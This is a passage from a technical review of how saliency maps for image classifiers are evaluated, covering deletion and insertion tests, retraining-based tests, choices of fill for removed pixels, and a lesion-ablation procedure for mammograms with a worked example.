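Here $f$ is the output, $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ removals, $L$ is the total number of removals, and the angle brackets mean an average over all images. A larger score is better. In the invented example, removing the most salient pixels first scores 0.54 and random removal scores 0.36.

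Samek and colleagues compared three kinds of map on 5,040 photographs from each of three collections. The first was the plain gradient map. The second, deconvolution, passes a signal back through the network and discards negative values at every ReLU. The third, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), divides the output among the units of each layer according to their contributions, keeping the total the same. LRP scored best on all three collections, and deconvolution came second. Several of the researchers had also invented LRP, although the test does not use LRP's rules.

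On the SUN397 image collection, the plain gradient did worse than random removal. The network had trained on a different collection, MIT Places, where the gradient beat random removal at least for the first patches. Samek and colleagues suggest that gradients are less informative on images unlike those the network trained on.

They also found that the score rose with a small network's accuracy during training. A difference in score between two networks may therefore reflect the networks more than the maps, so a comparison of methods should use the same network.

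### Necessity and sufficiency

Petsiuk and colleagues (2018) paired the deletion test with an insertion test in the paper that introduced RISE, a saliency method that uses random masks. The insertion test starts with an image made entirely of fill and restores the original pixels, most salient first, so a larger area under the curve is better. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) describes the two as the most popular tests of faithfulness.

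Deletion tests whether the highlighted region is necessary for the output, while insertion tests whether it is sufficient without the rest of the image. In the invented example, if both tests use the same fill, the most salient quarter of the image alone gives an output of 0.70, and the area under the insertion curve is 0.7325, the same as the area under the deletion curve when the least salient pixels are removed first.

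The two tests can favour different maps. Suppose an image has four equal patches, with one mass extending across patches A and B and another across C and D. The network outputs 0.90 if at least one mass is fully visible, and 0.10 otherwise.

| Ranking | Outputs during deletion | Deletion area | Outputs during insertion | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, B, D | 0.90, 0.90, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.40 |
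| A, B, C, D | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Average over all orders | | 0.47 | | 0.47 |

The ranking A, C, B, D does best on deletion because the first two removals damage both masses. The ranking A, B, C, D does best on insertion because the first two additions restore one whole mass. Each ranking does worse than random on the other test. Reporting only one test therefore means choosing, perhaps without realising it, whether the map should rank part of each mass first or all of one mass first.

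Some methods are designed to find sufficient regions. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) search for a small region that preserves the network's output when other content replaces the rest of the image. They point out that a pixel can strongly affect the output even though other parts of the image contain the same information. Their method often found different sufficient regions for different types of network, even when the regions preserved the outputs about equally well.

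Deletion and insertion are also useful when localization can't provide independent evidence. In *Per-Lesion Mask-Supervised Attention for Multi-Label Diabetic Retinopathy Lesion Detection*, Alghamdi, Alsolami and Saleh (2026) trained a network's attention maps to match expert outlines of lesions in the retina. Good overlap with those outlines mainly shows that the training worked, so they used deletion and insertion to check whether the predictions depended on the highlighted regions.

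### The symmetric relevance gain

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, combine the two opposite orders of removal into one score. Let $M$ be the area with the most salient pixels removed first, $L$ the area with the least salient removed first and $R$ the area for random removal. The symmetric relevance gain (SRG) adds the map's advantage over random removal in each direction:

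$$\mathrm{SRG} = (R - M) + (L - R) = L - M$$

In the invented example, this is 0.225 + 0.1825 = 0.4075. A random ranking scores 0 on average, so the score already includes the comparison with random removal, even though $R$ cancels out.

Using both removal orders instead of one reduces the fill's influence on the largest possible score. If the output is a probability, $R - M$ can't exceed $R$ and $L - R$ can't exceed $1 - R$, so the two limits always add up to 1. A fill that quickly destroys the prediction makes $R$ small, so no map can beat random removal by much when the most salient pixels are removed first, but a map can beat it by a lot when the least salient pixels are removed first.

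Blücher and colleagues ranked LRP and several gradient methods with 40 versions of the test, which differed in the fill, the number of patches and the network. Removing the most salient patches first produced 17 different rankings, and removing the least salient first produced 23. Someone promoting a method could therefore pick a version in which it does well. The SRG produced 7 rankings, which differed only in the order of neighbouring or low-ranked methods. For LRP, the variance of the SRG across the 40 versions was 0.0005, compared with 0.011 and 0.013 for the gains from the two removal orders.

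They then compared methods on one setup, with each photograph divided into 25 patches:

| Method | SRG |
|---|---|
| Shapley values (the basis of SHAP) | 0.40–0.47 |
| LRP | 0.35 |
| Plain gradient | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zero | 0.23 |
| Gradient times input | 0.05 |

Integrated Gradients did slightly worse than the plain gradient, even though it has the stronger theoretical justification. Shapley values have an advantage in this test because their calculation also removes patches. The range in the table covers different fills, and Shapley values scored higher than LRP even with the least suitable one.

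Different maps can get the same score even when the measure is stable. In the example with two masses, both rankings have an SRG of 0, the same as a random ranking, although one is better for necessity and the other for sufficiency. Picard and colleagues also tried the SRG with more methods and fills and found that its rankings were not always consistent.

### Removing pixels and retraining

A fall in the output can mean that the removed pixels mattered or that the altered image is out of distribution. Hooker and colleagues (2019) tried to separate these causes with a test called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). As *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) describes it, researchers compute a saliency map for every training image, replace the most salient pixels, and train a new network with the same design and starting weights on the altered images. Because the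 new network was trained on altered images, they are no longer out of distribution for it. If its accuracy is much lower than the original network's, the removed pixels contained information that the task needs.

Hooker and colleagues reported that many popular methods did no better than removing pixels at random. The only methods that beat random removal were some that combine the maps from many noisy copies of an image.

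The main objection to ROAR is that the retrained network is not the one the maps explain. The invented mammogram network described earlier relied on a label printed in the corner of the film and ignored the mass, so a faithful map would mark the label. If researchers removed the labels from all the training images, a new network could learn to use the masses and be just as accurate, and ROAR would give the faithful map a poor score. ROAR therefore tests whether a network can learn the task from the remaining pixels, which may have little to do with what the original network used.

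ROAR also gives each method one score for a whole dataset, so it can't check the map for a particular patient. Retraining the model after each round of removal takes a lot of compute. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* proposes ROAD, a test that needs less compute because it uses a better method of filling in the removed regions instead of retraining.

### How far the scores agree

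Tomsett and colleagues examined whether removal tests give consistent results, but left ROAR out of their experiments. They scored four saliency methods and a simple edge detector on 10,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, using a network with 86% accuracy. They removed up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels in each image, one at a time.

When the most salient pixels were removed first, either gradient times input or SHAP did best, depending on the fill. When the least salient were removed first, the ranking reversed, with the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition (a method related to LRP) scoring best and gradient times input worst. The edge detector doesn't use the network, so its success can't be due to faithfulness. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that it did well because it gives low scores to large areas of even colour, and replacing these with the average colour of the dataset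 removes little useful information.

They also measured whether the test ranked the methods in the same order on every image, using Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings for different images, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give an alpha of 1 and random ones give 0. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. The highest alpha in the study was 0.48, and without the edge detector it was 0.37.

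An average score over thousands of images can therefore be precise and still be a poor guide to which method works best on the next image. Some of the inconsistency between images may be real, because one method might describe the network better on some images and worse on others. Without knowing the right map for each image, we can't tell how much of it comes from the test. Tomsett and colleagues studied only one small network, and they present their results as proof that such scores can be unreliable, not that they always are.

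*Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) uses the same statistic and proposes changes to network training to make the rankings more consistent. This could help with future networks, but not with checking the maps of a network already in use.

Scores meant to measure faithfulness also agree poorly with one another. Tomsett and colleagues tested one that removes each pixel on its own and correlates the fall in output with that pixel's saliency. Its correlation with the score for removing the most salient pixels first ranged from 0 to 0.34, depending on the saliency method.

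Wu and colleagues object to removing pixels cumulatively. When the least salient tenth of an image is removed, the other nine tenths are already missing, so the curve doesn't measure what that tenth contributes to the intact image. Their own score, which replaces one group of pixels at a time, had a rank correlation of only 0.18 to 0.22 with four common removal scores, while those four had an average correlation of 0.48 with one another. Low correlation doesn't show which score is right, but Wu and colleagues report that the common scores failed to distinguish some leading methods from random maps.

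More recent experiments have not settled the matter. In the 2026 brain tumour study by Akter and colleagues, three removal tests led to three different conclusions about the same pair of networks. Picard and colleagues found that changing the fill affected insertion's ranking of methods much less than deletion's. However, about 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images. Insertion starts with an image that is all fill, so it may mainly reward maps that quickly make the image resemble the training data again.

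### Choices that change the result

Some of this disagreement comes from choices that papers don't always explain, such as whether to record the logit or the probability. The pneumonia network in *When Explanations Lie* gave one chest X-ray a probability of 0.99999964. Lowering the difference between its two logits by 10 would still leave a probability of 0.992, so the deletion curve would look flat. Very confident predictions are common, and in Tomsett and colleagues' experiment, 59% of the images had a probability above 0.99. Gradient times input and SHAP did worse than random when the least salient pixels were deleted first, but better than random on the 1,600 images with a probability of 0.8 or less.

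Logits avoid this flattening, but they have no fixed range, so a few images with very large logits can dominate an average. The SRG also no longer has an upper limit of 1. With several classes, the difference between two logits is still safer than a single logit.

Researchers must also choose which class's score to track as they remove pixels. Samek and colleagues used the class the network predicted, which requires no labels. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) describes pixel flipping as a test of the correct class. The choice matters only when the network is wrong. If it classifies a malignant mass as benign, a map for "benign" should mark the pixels that raised the benign score, and removing them may well raise the malignant score. The test should therefore track the class that the map explains, even if another class becomes more probable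 during removal.

When a model correctly predicts "benign", a flat deletion curve is weak evidence against the saliency map. The prediction may be based on the absence of a lesion anywhere in the image, and removing a patch of healthy tissue does not create one.

Patch size affects how much the image is damaged and how much detail the test can check. Neighbouring pixels contain much of the same information, so removing one takes away very little. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) found that isolated missing pixels also lower the output, whatever information they contained. Large patches reduce this problem but hide detail. With 25 equal patches, each patch of a 1,000-by-1,000-pixel mammogram contains 40,000 pixels, so the test couldn't tell a map that marks a tiny calcification from one that marks the tissue around it. In Blücher and colleagues' experiments,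 the number of patches predicted the final ranking at least as well as the choice of fill.

The share of the image removed can also determine which method scores best. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review, found that the output fell fastest at first with Integrated Gradients but then levelled off. A test that stops early, as Samek and colleagues' did at 15.7%, favours such a map more than a test that removes the whole image does. The share removed matters even more when lesions are small. If a lesion covers 1% of a scan and the first step removes 10%, that step removes the lesion and nine times as much other tissue, even with a perfect map. Every later step measures the effect of removing tissue from a scan that no longer contains the lesion.

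## What to put in place of the removed pixels

A deletion test needs a new value for every pixel it removes, because a network can't run on an image with missing pixels. A convolutional network's filters multiply and add the values in a complete grid of numbers. Even zero is a replacement value, because it stands for a particular shade.

Nearly all fills fit one formula. If $M$ is 1 at the removed pixels and 0 elsewhere, and $\tilde{x}$ is an image that supplies the new values, the altered image is

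$$x' = (1-M)\odot x + M\odot\tilde{x}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The choice of $\tilde{x}$ can cause two opposite errors.

One problem is that the fill itself changes the output, because the altered image is out of distribution. For example, a filter that subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour gives 0 everywhere in even tissue of brightness 5. If a stretch of that tissue is blacked out, the filter gives −5 at one end of the hole and 5 at the other, so later layers receive two strong edges created by the fill.

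The other error is that the fill leaves evidence behind, either because it copies too much from the original pixels and their surroundings or because the shape of the removed region reveals what was there. Suppose a mass adds 2.0 to a cancer logit. If filling the region with black lowers the logit by another 0.8, the measured reliance is 2.8. If a blurred fill preserves half of the evidence, the measured reliance may be only 1.0.

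### Black, mean colour and noise

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, use the term "missingness bias" for errors that a network makes because of what replaces the removed pixels. They divided 10,000 ImageNet photographs into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and blacked out some of the patches. When a random half of each photograph was blacked out, a ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Scattered black squares look like a crossword, so the network was apparently classifying the blacked-out patches.

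The predictions changed quickly even when unimportant patches were removed first. By the time a quarter of the image was gone, the new labels were mostly unrelated to the original ones. The results were similar when the fill was the dataset's average colour, one random colour per image or a random colour for each pixel. The bias was smaller with very large patches, which is mildly reassuring for lesion ablation because it usually removes one connected region rather than dozens of scattered squares.

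Missingness bias can make a removal test useless. Jain and colleagues tested four sets of maps on the ResNet: LIME maps for the ResNet itself, LIME maps for a second ResNet trained from a different random start, LIME maps for a vision transformer, and random maps. Removing the top-ranked patches changed the predictions at about the same rate for all four, so the test could not distinguish an explanation of this network from a random one. Training the ResNet on images with half of the patches blacked out solved the problem but, as in ROAR, produced a different network.

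LIME works by removing patches of the image, so the fill also affects its maps. When the researchers computed the ResNet's maps with eight different fill colours, the top-ranked patches overlapped from one colour to another hardly more than random selections would.

### Blur

Replacing the region with a blurred copy avoids sharp edges and keeps roughly the right colours. Jain and colleagues found less missingness bias with a Gaussian blur of standard deviation 10 pixels than with plain colours. But they could still roughly recognise the subject of a photograph after blurring all of it, so the network may also recognise it.

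Blurring removes more of the evidence from a small target than from a large one. The same blur leaves the centre of a round mass 100 pixels wide almost unchanged, but a calcification 2 pixels wide keeps less than 1% of its contrast. A researcher who used one blur for both would conclude that the network relied on calcifications and not on masses, even if it relied on both equally.

### Interpolation from neighbouring pixels

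ROAD, the test introduced in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, estimates each missing pixel from the eight pixels around it:

$$x_{i,j} = \frac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \frac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

If the direct neighbours are 10, 20, 30 and 40 and the diagonal ones are all 40, the missing pixel becomes 30. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, their equations depend on one another, so a computer solves them together. ROAD then adds a little random noise, because otherwise a network could learn to recognise pixels that are exact averages.

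ROAD is designed to keep the shape of the hole from revealing the answer. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right, and a good saliency map marks the object. Deleting the marked pixels removes the object but leaves a hole on the same side. In a test with retraining, such as ROAR, the new network can learn to use the hole's position to get the answer. Its accuracy then stays high, so the good map gets a bad score.

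They described this leak with mutual information, $I$, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For the class $C$, the mask $M$ and the filled image $x'$,

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x')$$

The left side is the information the altered image gives about the class, which limits how accurate the new network can be. The right side is the information in the remaining pixels once the mask is known, plus the information in the mask, minus what the mask would add for someone who already has the filled image. In the left-or-right task, the remaining pixels contain 0 bits and the mask contains 1 bit. With a black fill, the mask is visible in the image, so the last term is 0 and the total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the fill hides the hole perfectly, the last term is 1 and the total is 0 bits, which is correct for an image without its object.

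The leak was large on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. A network trained only on the masks, without any pixel values, reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. The developers also trained a small network to identify which pixels had been filled in. It made almost no mistakes when the fill was the dataset's average colour, but far more when the fill was interpolated.

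They then ranked eight saliency methods with different versions of the test. Without retraining, when the removed pixels were filled with the average colour, the ranking from removing the most salient pixels first was unrelated to the ranking from removing the least salient first, with a rank correlation of 0.01. Interpolation raised the correlation to 0.58. It also made the rankings with and without retraining similar, with correlations of 0.84 when the most salient pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least salient were. Skipping the retraining cut the time to evaluate one method from about 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

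This leak matters less when researchers test an unchanged network, because it has had no chance to learn what holes mean. The greater danger in lesion ablation is that interpolation copies from the edge of the hole. Suppose healthy tissue has a brightness of 3 and a mass 8, and the outline runs slightly inside the mass. Every pixel around the hole is then 8, so interpolation fills the hole with 8 and puts the mass back. A wider outline avoids this. In a large hole, interpolation also produces a smooth patch without the fine texture of real tissue.

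### Dropping patches from a transformer

A vision transformer represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. Dropping the token before the first attention layer removes the patch without needing a fill. The remaining tokens keep their position codes, so the network still has information about where each one belongs. Attention masking has the same effect, by setting all attention to the removed patches to 0. If a token's attention weights for three patches are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, masking the first patch changes the other two weights to 0.6 and 0.4.

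In the photograph experiments, Jain and colleagues dropped tokens from a small vision transformer, ViT-S, wherever they had blacked out patches for the ResNet. The transformer often kept its prediction with large parts of the image missing, and when the prediction changed, the new label was usually related to the old one. The transformer's own LIME maps now did better than the other three sets in the removal test, and random maps changed few predictions. Training with missing patches made almost no difference, which suggests that the original transformer already handled them well.

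Some of this stability comes from the transformer itself. ViT-S still showed much less bias than the ResNet when the researchers blacked out patches instead of dropping them, though dropping them worked better. Comparing a ResNet with blacked-out patches to a transformer with dropped tokens therefore exaggerates the benefit of dropping tokens.

Dropping tokens is also imprecise, because a lesion outline rarely follows the patch grid. Jain and colleagues dropped every patch that touched the region being removed. A lesion 10 pixels wide can touch four patches, and dropping them removes an area 32 pixels wide, most of it healthy tissue. Convolutional networks don't have tokens to drop, so they still need a fill.

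### Four kinds of removal on breast MRI

Poolpol and colleagues compared attention masking with three fills on a medical classifier. They used 1,022 MRI samples, each showing one breast and labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They split these by patient into 792 for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing. In their network, a pretrained vision transformer extracts features from each slice of the scan, and a second transformer combines the slices.

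They tested seven saliency methods:

- last-layer attention and attention rollout, which give the same map for every class;
- Grad-SAM, Gradient Attention Rollout and GMAR, which combine attention with gradients;
- Grad-CAM and HiResCAM.

The MRI values were measured in standard deviations from the mean. "Black" was −10 and "white" was +10, both outside the range of the test scans, so neither resembled real tissue. The third fill was each image's lowest value. The researchers removed patches in steps of 5%, most salient first, and calculated the area under the deletion curve, averaged over the three classes. Lower scores are better. The table covers the class-specific methods, and the two versions of GMAR scored the same.

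| Order of removal | Black | White | Lowest value in the image | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.369 | 0.376 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black fill, Grad-CAM beat random removal by only 0.008, and every method's 95% confidence interval overlapped that of random removal. With attention masking, Grad-CAM's advantage grew to 0.176, mostly because random removal became much less damaging. Grad-CAM's own score barely changed, from 0.347 to 0.336. The random score with black fill was also close to 1/3, the average across three classes if the network returned the same probabilities for every scan. A few black patches were probably enough to make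 the output almost independent of the image.

Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the fill. Their table supports a narrower claim. Gradient Attention Rollout was first under black, Grad-CAM was first under white and under the lowest value, and the two tied under attention masking. But these two methods took the top two places with every fill, and HiResCAM always came last of the class-specific methods. What changed most was the distance from random removal. Someone who used only the black fill could have concluded that none of the maps was faithful. (GMAR's score under attention masking is also uncertain, because another table in the study gives 0.445 and 0.447 for its two versions instead of 0.412.)

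The rest of the study used attention masking. On the insertion test, where higher is better, Grad-CAM scored 0.637, Gradient Attention Rollout 0.621 and random order 0.505. Over the first 30% of deletion, where lower is better, Gradient Attention Rollout did slightly better than Grad-CAM, scoring 0.110 against 0.117.

To compare these methods fairly with plain attention, the researchers also averaged each gradient method's maps over the three classes. This worsened Grad-CAM's deletion score from 0.336 to 0.475, which is not far from the score for random removal and worse than last-layer attention's 0.407. Most of Grad-CAM's advantage in this study therefore came from using maps specific to the class being explained.

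The classifier was correct on 57% of the test samples and recognised 53% of the malignant ones. Poolpol and colleagues argue that an explanation should describe a weak model as faithfully as a strong one. That is true, but the curves cannot fall as far when a network's predictions are less confident, and one network tested on 116 samples is little evidence for choosing a saliency method. The study is much better evidence that a value far outside the normal range is a poor replacement for removed pixels.

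### Painting in plausible content

An inpainting model fills a hole in a picture with content that fits the rest. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) tested three saliency methods that remove parts of a photograph, using an inpainting model to fill the removed parts instead of the usual grey, noise or blur. The resulting maps were at least as accurate as the originals on three benchmarks, and they depended less on the methods' settings.

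A general inpainting model may restore the object that the test is meant to remove, since the surroundings often suggest it. Afshar, Hashembeiki and colleagues (2024), in *IBO*, avoided this in images of lymph node tissue by training their model only on samples without cancer. It is a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into an image by removing a little noise at a time. To fill a hole, it starts with noise inside the hole and keeps restoring the real surroundings as it removes the noise. It also repeatedly goes back over its steps so that the new tissue blends with the original.

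The classifier, a ResNet-50, separated tumour from normal tissue with 98.6% accuracy. The researchers computed seven kinds of heat map, including Grad-CAM and several of its variants, for 100 tumour images. They divided each map into five levels of saliency, painted over the top four in turn and recorded the predicted probability of a tumour after each step.

They measured how unnatural the altered images were with LPIPS, which compares two images using the features of another trained network and equals 0 if they are identical. After all four steps, the average was 0.22 for inpainting, 0.39 for blur, 0.45 for interpolation and 0.56 for black. But they compared the altered images with the original tumour image, so a low LPIPS score alone can't show that the cancer is gone, because a fill that put the tumour back exactly would have scored 0.

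Afshar and colleagues also report that inpainting put five of the seven saliency methods in their expected place in the ranking (71% accuracy), compared with three (42%) for the best other fill. The expected ranking came from the heat maps' overlap with the tumour outlines, so it measures localization, not faithfulness. Five of the methods also had almost the same overlap, between 0.644 and 0.648, so their expected order could easily be due to chance. All six fills ranked the two clear cases the same way, with Full-Grad best and Eigen-CAM worst. The experiment shows that a model trained on healthy tissue can produce a more natural-looking fill, but it is weak evidence that this fill makes faithfulness tests more accurate.

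Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, use the image generator Stable Diffusion to inpaint the most salient 10–50% of each photograph's patches as the class with the second-highest score. A map gets points only if the classifier then switches to that class. It gets more if the classifier's map for the new class falls mostly on repainted patches or on patches that already supported that class. This rules out cases where a damaged photograph becomes a "jigsaw puzzle".

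They compared their inpainting test with tests that delete pixels, blur them or replace them with average colours. In those three tests, removing randomly chosen pixels often changed the prediction even when most of the picture was still visible. They also rescaled each test's scores to the same range and calculated the average distance between the scores of real saliency methods and those of random maps. For VGG, the distance was 0.55 with inpainting, 0.42 with blur, 0.18 with deletion and 0.10 with average colours. For a vision transformer, blur and average colours did about as well as inpainting. But the calculation ignores the sign of the distance, so a test that ranked every real method below random could also do well.

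For the convolutional networks, SmoothGrad scored best with all the older fills, but Grad-CAM or Full-Grad scored best with inpainting. Cohen and colleagues suspect that removing SmoothGrad's scattered pixels causes more damage, whatever those pixels contain. This fits the finding in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* that isolated missing pixels lower the output by themselves.

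Participants in a 22-person user study strongly preferred the maps that the inpainting test ranked highest, but this is evidence only that those maps are plausible. The test also measures something different from ablation, because it adds evidence for another class as well as removing evidence for the first. A medical equivalent would repaint a malignant mass as a benign one instead of as healthy tissue. The test works only for classes that the generator can draw well enough for the classifier to recognise, which was 661 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes for ResNet and VGG.

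### Adversarial values

In *AIM*, Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026) replace the pixels that the saliency map selects with values from an adversarial copy of the image. Their method, Adversarial Information Masking, makes this copy by changing every pixel slightly over ten rounds of gradient steps to increase the network's error. They set the size of the changes so that replacing the whole image would reduce accuracy to about chance.

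They tested eight saliency methods with three convolutional networks on pet photographs, ImageNet and brain MRI, and compared their method of replacing removed pixels with interpolation and with setting the pixels to 0. One of their scores, where higher is better, is the average drop in accuracy as they remove up to half of the pixels, starting with the most salient, divided by the drop when they remove all of them.

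| Order of removal | Adversarial values | Interpolation | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Plain gradient | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Random | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

When zeros replace the removed pixels, Grad-CAM looks no better than random removal and Integrated Gradients looks best. The other two fills reverse that ranking. When the score also counted removal starting from the least salient pixels, Grad-CAM came out ahead with all three fills, scoring 0.56 against 0.39 with zeros. This is another reason to use both removal orders, as the symmetric relevance gain does.

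Hsieh and colleagues also checked whether the two removal orders produced similar rankings of the methods. The best fill depended on the images. On ImageNet, the rank correlations were 0.76 to 0.82 with interpolation, 0.49 to 0.61 with adversarial values and −0.62 to −0.31 with zeros. On brain MRI, adversarial values did best, at 0.54 to 0.64, while interpolation ranged from −0.02 to 0.53. Across all their tasks, which included sound and brain-wave recordings, adversarial values did best in 30 of 48 set-ups.

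Their other check is less informative. They tested whether a random map scores the same in both removal orders, and treated any difference as bias from the fill. But the reverse of a random order is also random, so the difference should average 0 with any fill, however bad. On images, it was practically 0 whether the fill was zeros or adversarial values.

Adversarial values are designed to mislead the network rather than to remove the lesion, and they might lower a cancer score by altering healthy tissue while the tumour remains visible. A resulting fall in accuracy shows that the network is vulnerable to changes in that region, which is closer to what a gradient measures than to the effect of removing a lesion.

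### Testing a fill before using it

None of these fills is safe for every network and every kind of image, so researchers should check their choice on the network they plan to test. The basic check applies the fill where there is no target:

1. Choose images without a lesion, or regions well away from one.
2. Fill regions of the same size and shape as the lesions in the study.
3. Run the network and record how much the logit changes each time, including the direction.
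4. Compare these changes with the change from filling in a real lesion.

If filling lesions lowers the logit by 2.0 and filling healthy regions changes it by only about 0.1, the fill itself explains little of the drop. If filling healthy regions changes the logit by 1.8, most of the apparent reliance on the lesion may come from the fill. The spread of the changes in healthy regions matters as well as the average, because changes of +1.8 and −1.8 cancel out.

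Jain and colleagues ran a similar check on 21,634 photographs that contained people. They removed the people, except where they overlapped with other objects, and compared each network's lists of the other objects before and after. The lists changed less for the transformer with dropped tokens than for the ResNet with black fill. Some change might be legitimate, since a person makes a tennis racket more likely, but the larger change with the ResNet suggests that the black fill itself may be affecting the predictions.

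The same ambiguity arises in scans. A network may use tissue far from the lesion, or a shortcut such as a printed label, and replacing those pixels will then change the output even if the fill is perfect. Repeating the check with several fills helps to show whether the change comes from the fill or from losing the original pixels. An effect that appears only with black is probably due to the black, while one that persists with interpolation, inpainting and dropped patches is more likely to reflect what the network uses.

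A fill that put the original pixels back would pass this check, because it would leave every logit unchanged on both healthy tissue and lesions. Researchers therefore also need to confirm that the lesion is gone, for example by showing the filled images to a radiologist or running a separate lesion detector on them.

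## Ablating the lesion

In a deletion test, researchers remove the pixels that a saliency map ranks highest, so each map produces a different set of altered images. Lesion ablation instead removes the region inside an expert's outline. The change in the network's output then depends only on the network, the image and the values used to fill the region, so it is the same for every map compared with it.

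Lesion ablation is therefore an independent check on the common inference in radiology that a network must be using the cancer because the saliency map is brightest there. Overlap between the map and the lesion can't show whether the network uses the lesion. Poolpol and colleagues show a malignant breast MRI case in which all the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion, although the methods' average deletion scores differed substantially.

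Lesion ablation uses the outline only to define what to remove, so the outline doesn't have to be a correct explanation of the network. If the network uses something other than the lesion, the measured reliance on the lesion is low, as it should be. The method therefore largely avoids an objection that Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues (2024) raise in *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification*. They object to scoring maps against expert annotations because experts can be wrong or overlook features that a network has learned.

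### The procedure

1. Run the network on the intact image and record the logit $z$ for the disease.
2. Take the lesion mask and widen it by a small margin.
3. Fill the widened region and run the unchanged network again.
4. Move the same shape to several control regions elsewhere in the image, and fill and test each one separately.
5. Subtract the average drop for the control regions from the drop for the lesion.
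6. Compare the result with the saliency that the map gives the lesion.
7. Repeat for many images and calculate the uncertainty by patient.

Jaheen calls the result of step 5 lesion-specific reliance. With $L$ for the widened lesion and $C_1$ to $C_K$ for the control regions, it is

$$R = \big[z(x) - z(x_{\setminus L})\big] - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[z(x) - z(x_{\setminus C_k})\big] = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z(x_{\setminus C_k}) - z(x_{\setminus L})$$

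The logit of the intact image cancels out, so the comparison is between images that all contain a filled hole of the same shape. If the fill lowers the logit by the same amount at every location, that effect cancels out too.

The margin keeps a fill based on the surroundings from copying the lesion's edge back into the hole. The edge can also be the most informative part of the lesion. Major, Lenis and colleagues searched mammograms for the smallest region whose replacement would lower a classifier's score, and found such regions around the circumference of masses (*Interpreting Medical Image Classifiers by Optimization Based Counterfactual Impact Analysis*, 2020). Jaheen used a margin of 5 mm. A much wider margin would remove a lot of healthy tissue and make it harder to attribute a drop in the score to the lesion.

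Step 3 must use the original network. In *Uncovering convolutional neural network decisions for diagnosing multiple sclerosis on conventional MRI*, researchers replaced hand-outlined lesions with the average brightness of nearby normal-looking white matter, but they retrained the network on the filled scans. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) was 96.1% with the original scans and 90.9% with the filled ones. The retrained network could therefore still learn a lot from the rest of the brain, or perhaps from the filled patches.

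As with ROAR, the retraining does not show how much the original network relied on the lesions. That network's LRP maps gave the lesions 9.7% of the positive relevance in patients, although lesions covered only 0.41% of the training scans. Running the original network on the filled scans would have tested whether the lesions had such a disproportionate influence.

Control regions come from the same image to keep the patient, the scanner and the rest of the anatomy constant. Jaheen used up to five per view, all inside the breast. These regions match the lesion's shape but not necessarily its tissue. If the lesion lies in glandular tissue and the control regions in fat, some of the difference may be due to the tissue rather than the disease. Some images also have no room for a control region. Jaheen could calculate reliance for 1,276 of 1,345 views, and the missing 69 probably include some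 of the largest lesions.

Step 7 is necessary because mammograms usually come in pairs, one from above and one from the side, and two views of the same cancer are not independent evidence. The 1,345 views came from 751 patients, about 1.8 each. If all of a patient's views gave the same result, treating them as separate cases would make the confidence interval about a quarter too narrow. Jaheen therefore drew 2,000 random samples of patients rather than views and recalculated the averages for each sample.

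### A worked example

Suppose a network gives a mammogram a malignancy logit of 2.0. Researchers fill in the mass and then, in separate runs, five control regions.

| Region filled | Logit afterwards | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Control 1 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Control 2 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| Control 3 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Control 4 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Control 5 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

The average drop for the control regions is 0.2, so lesion-specific reliance is 1.4 − 0.2 = 1.2.

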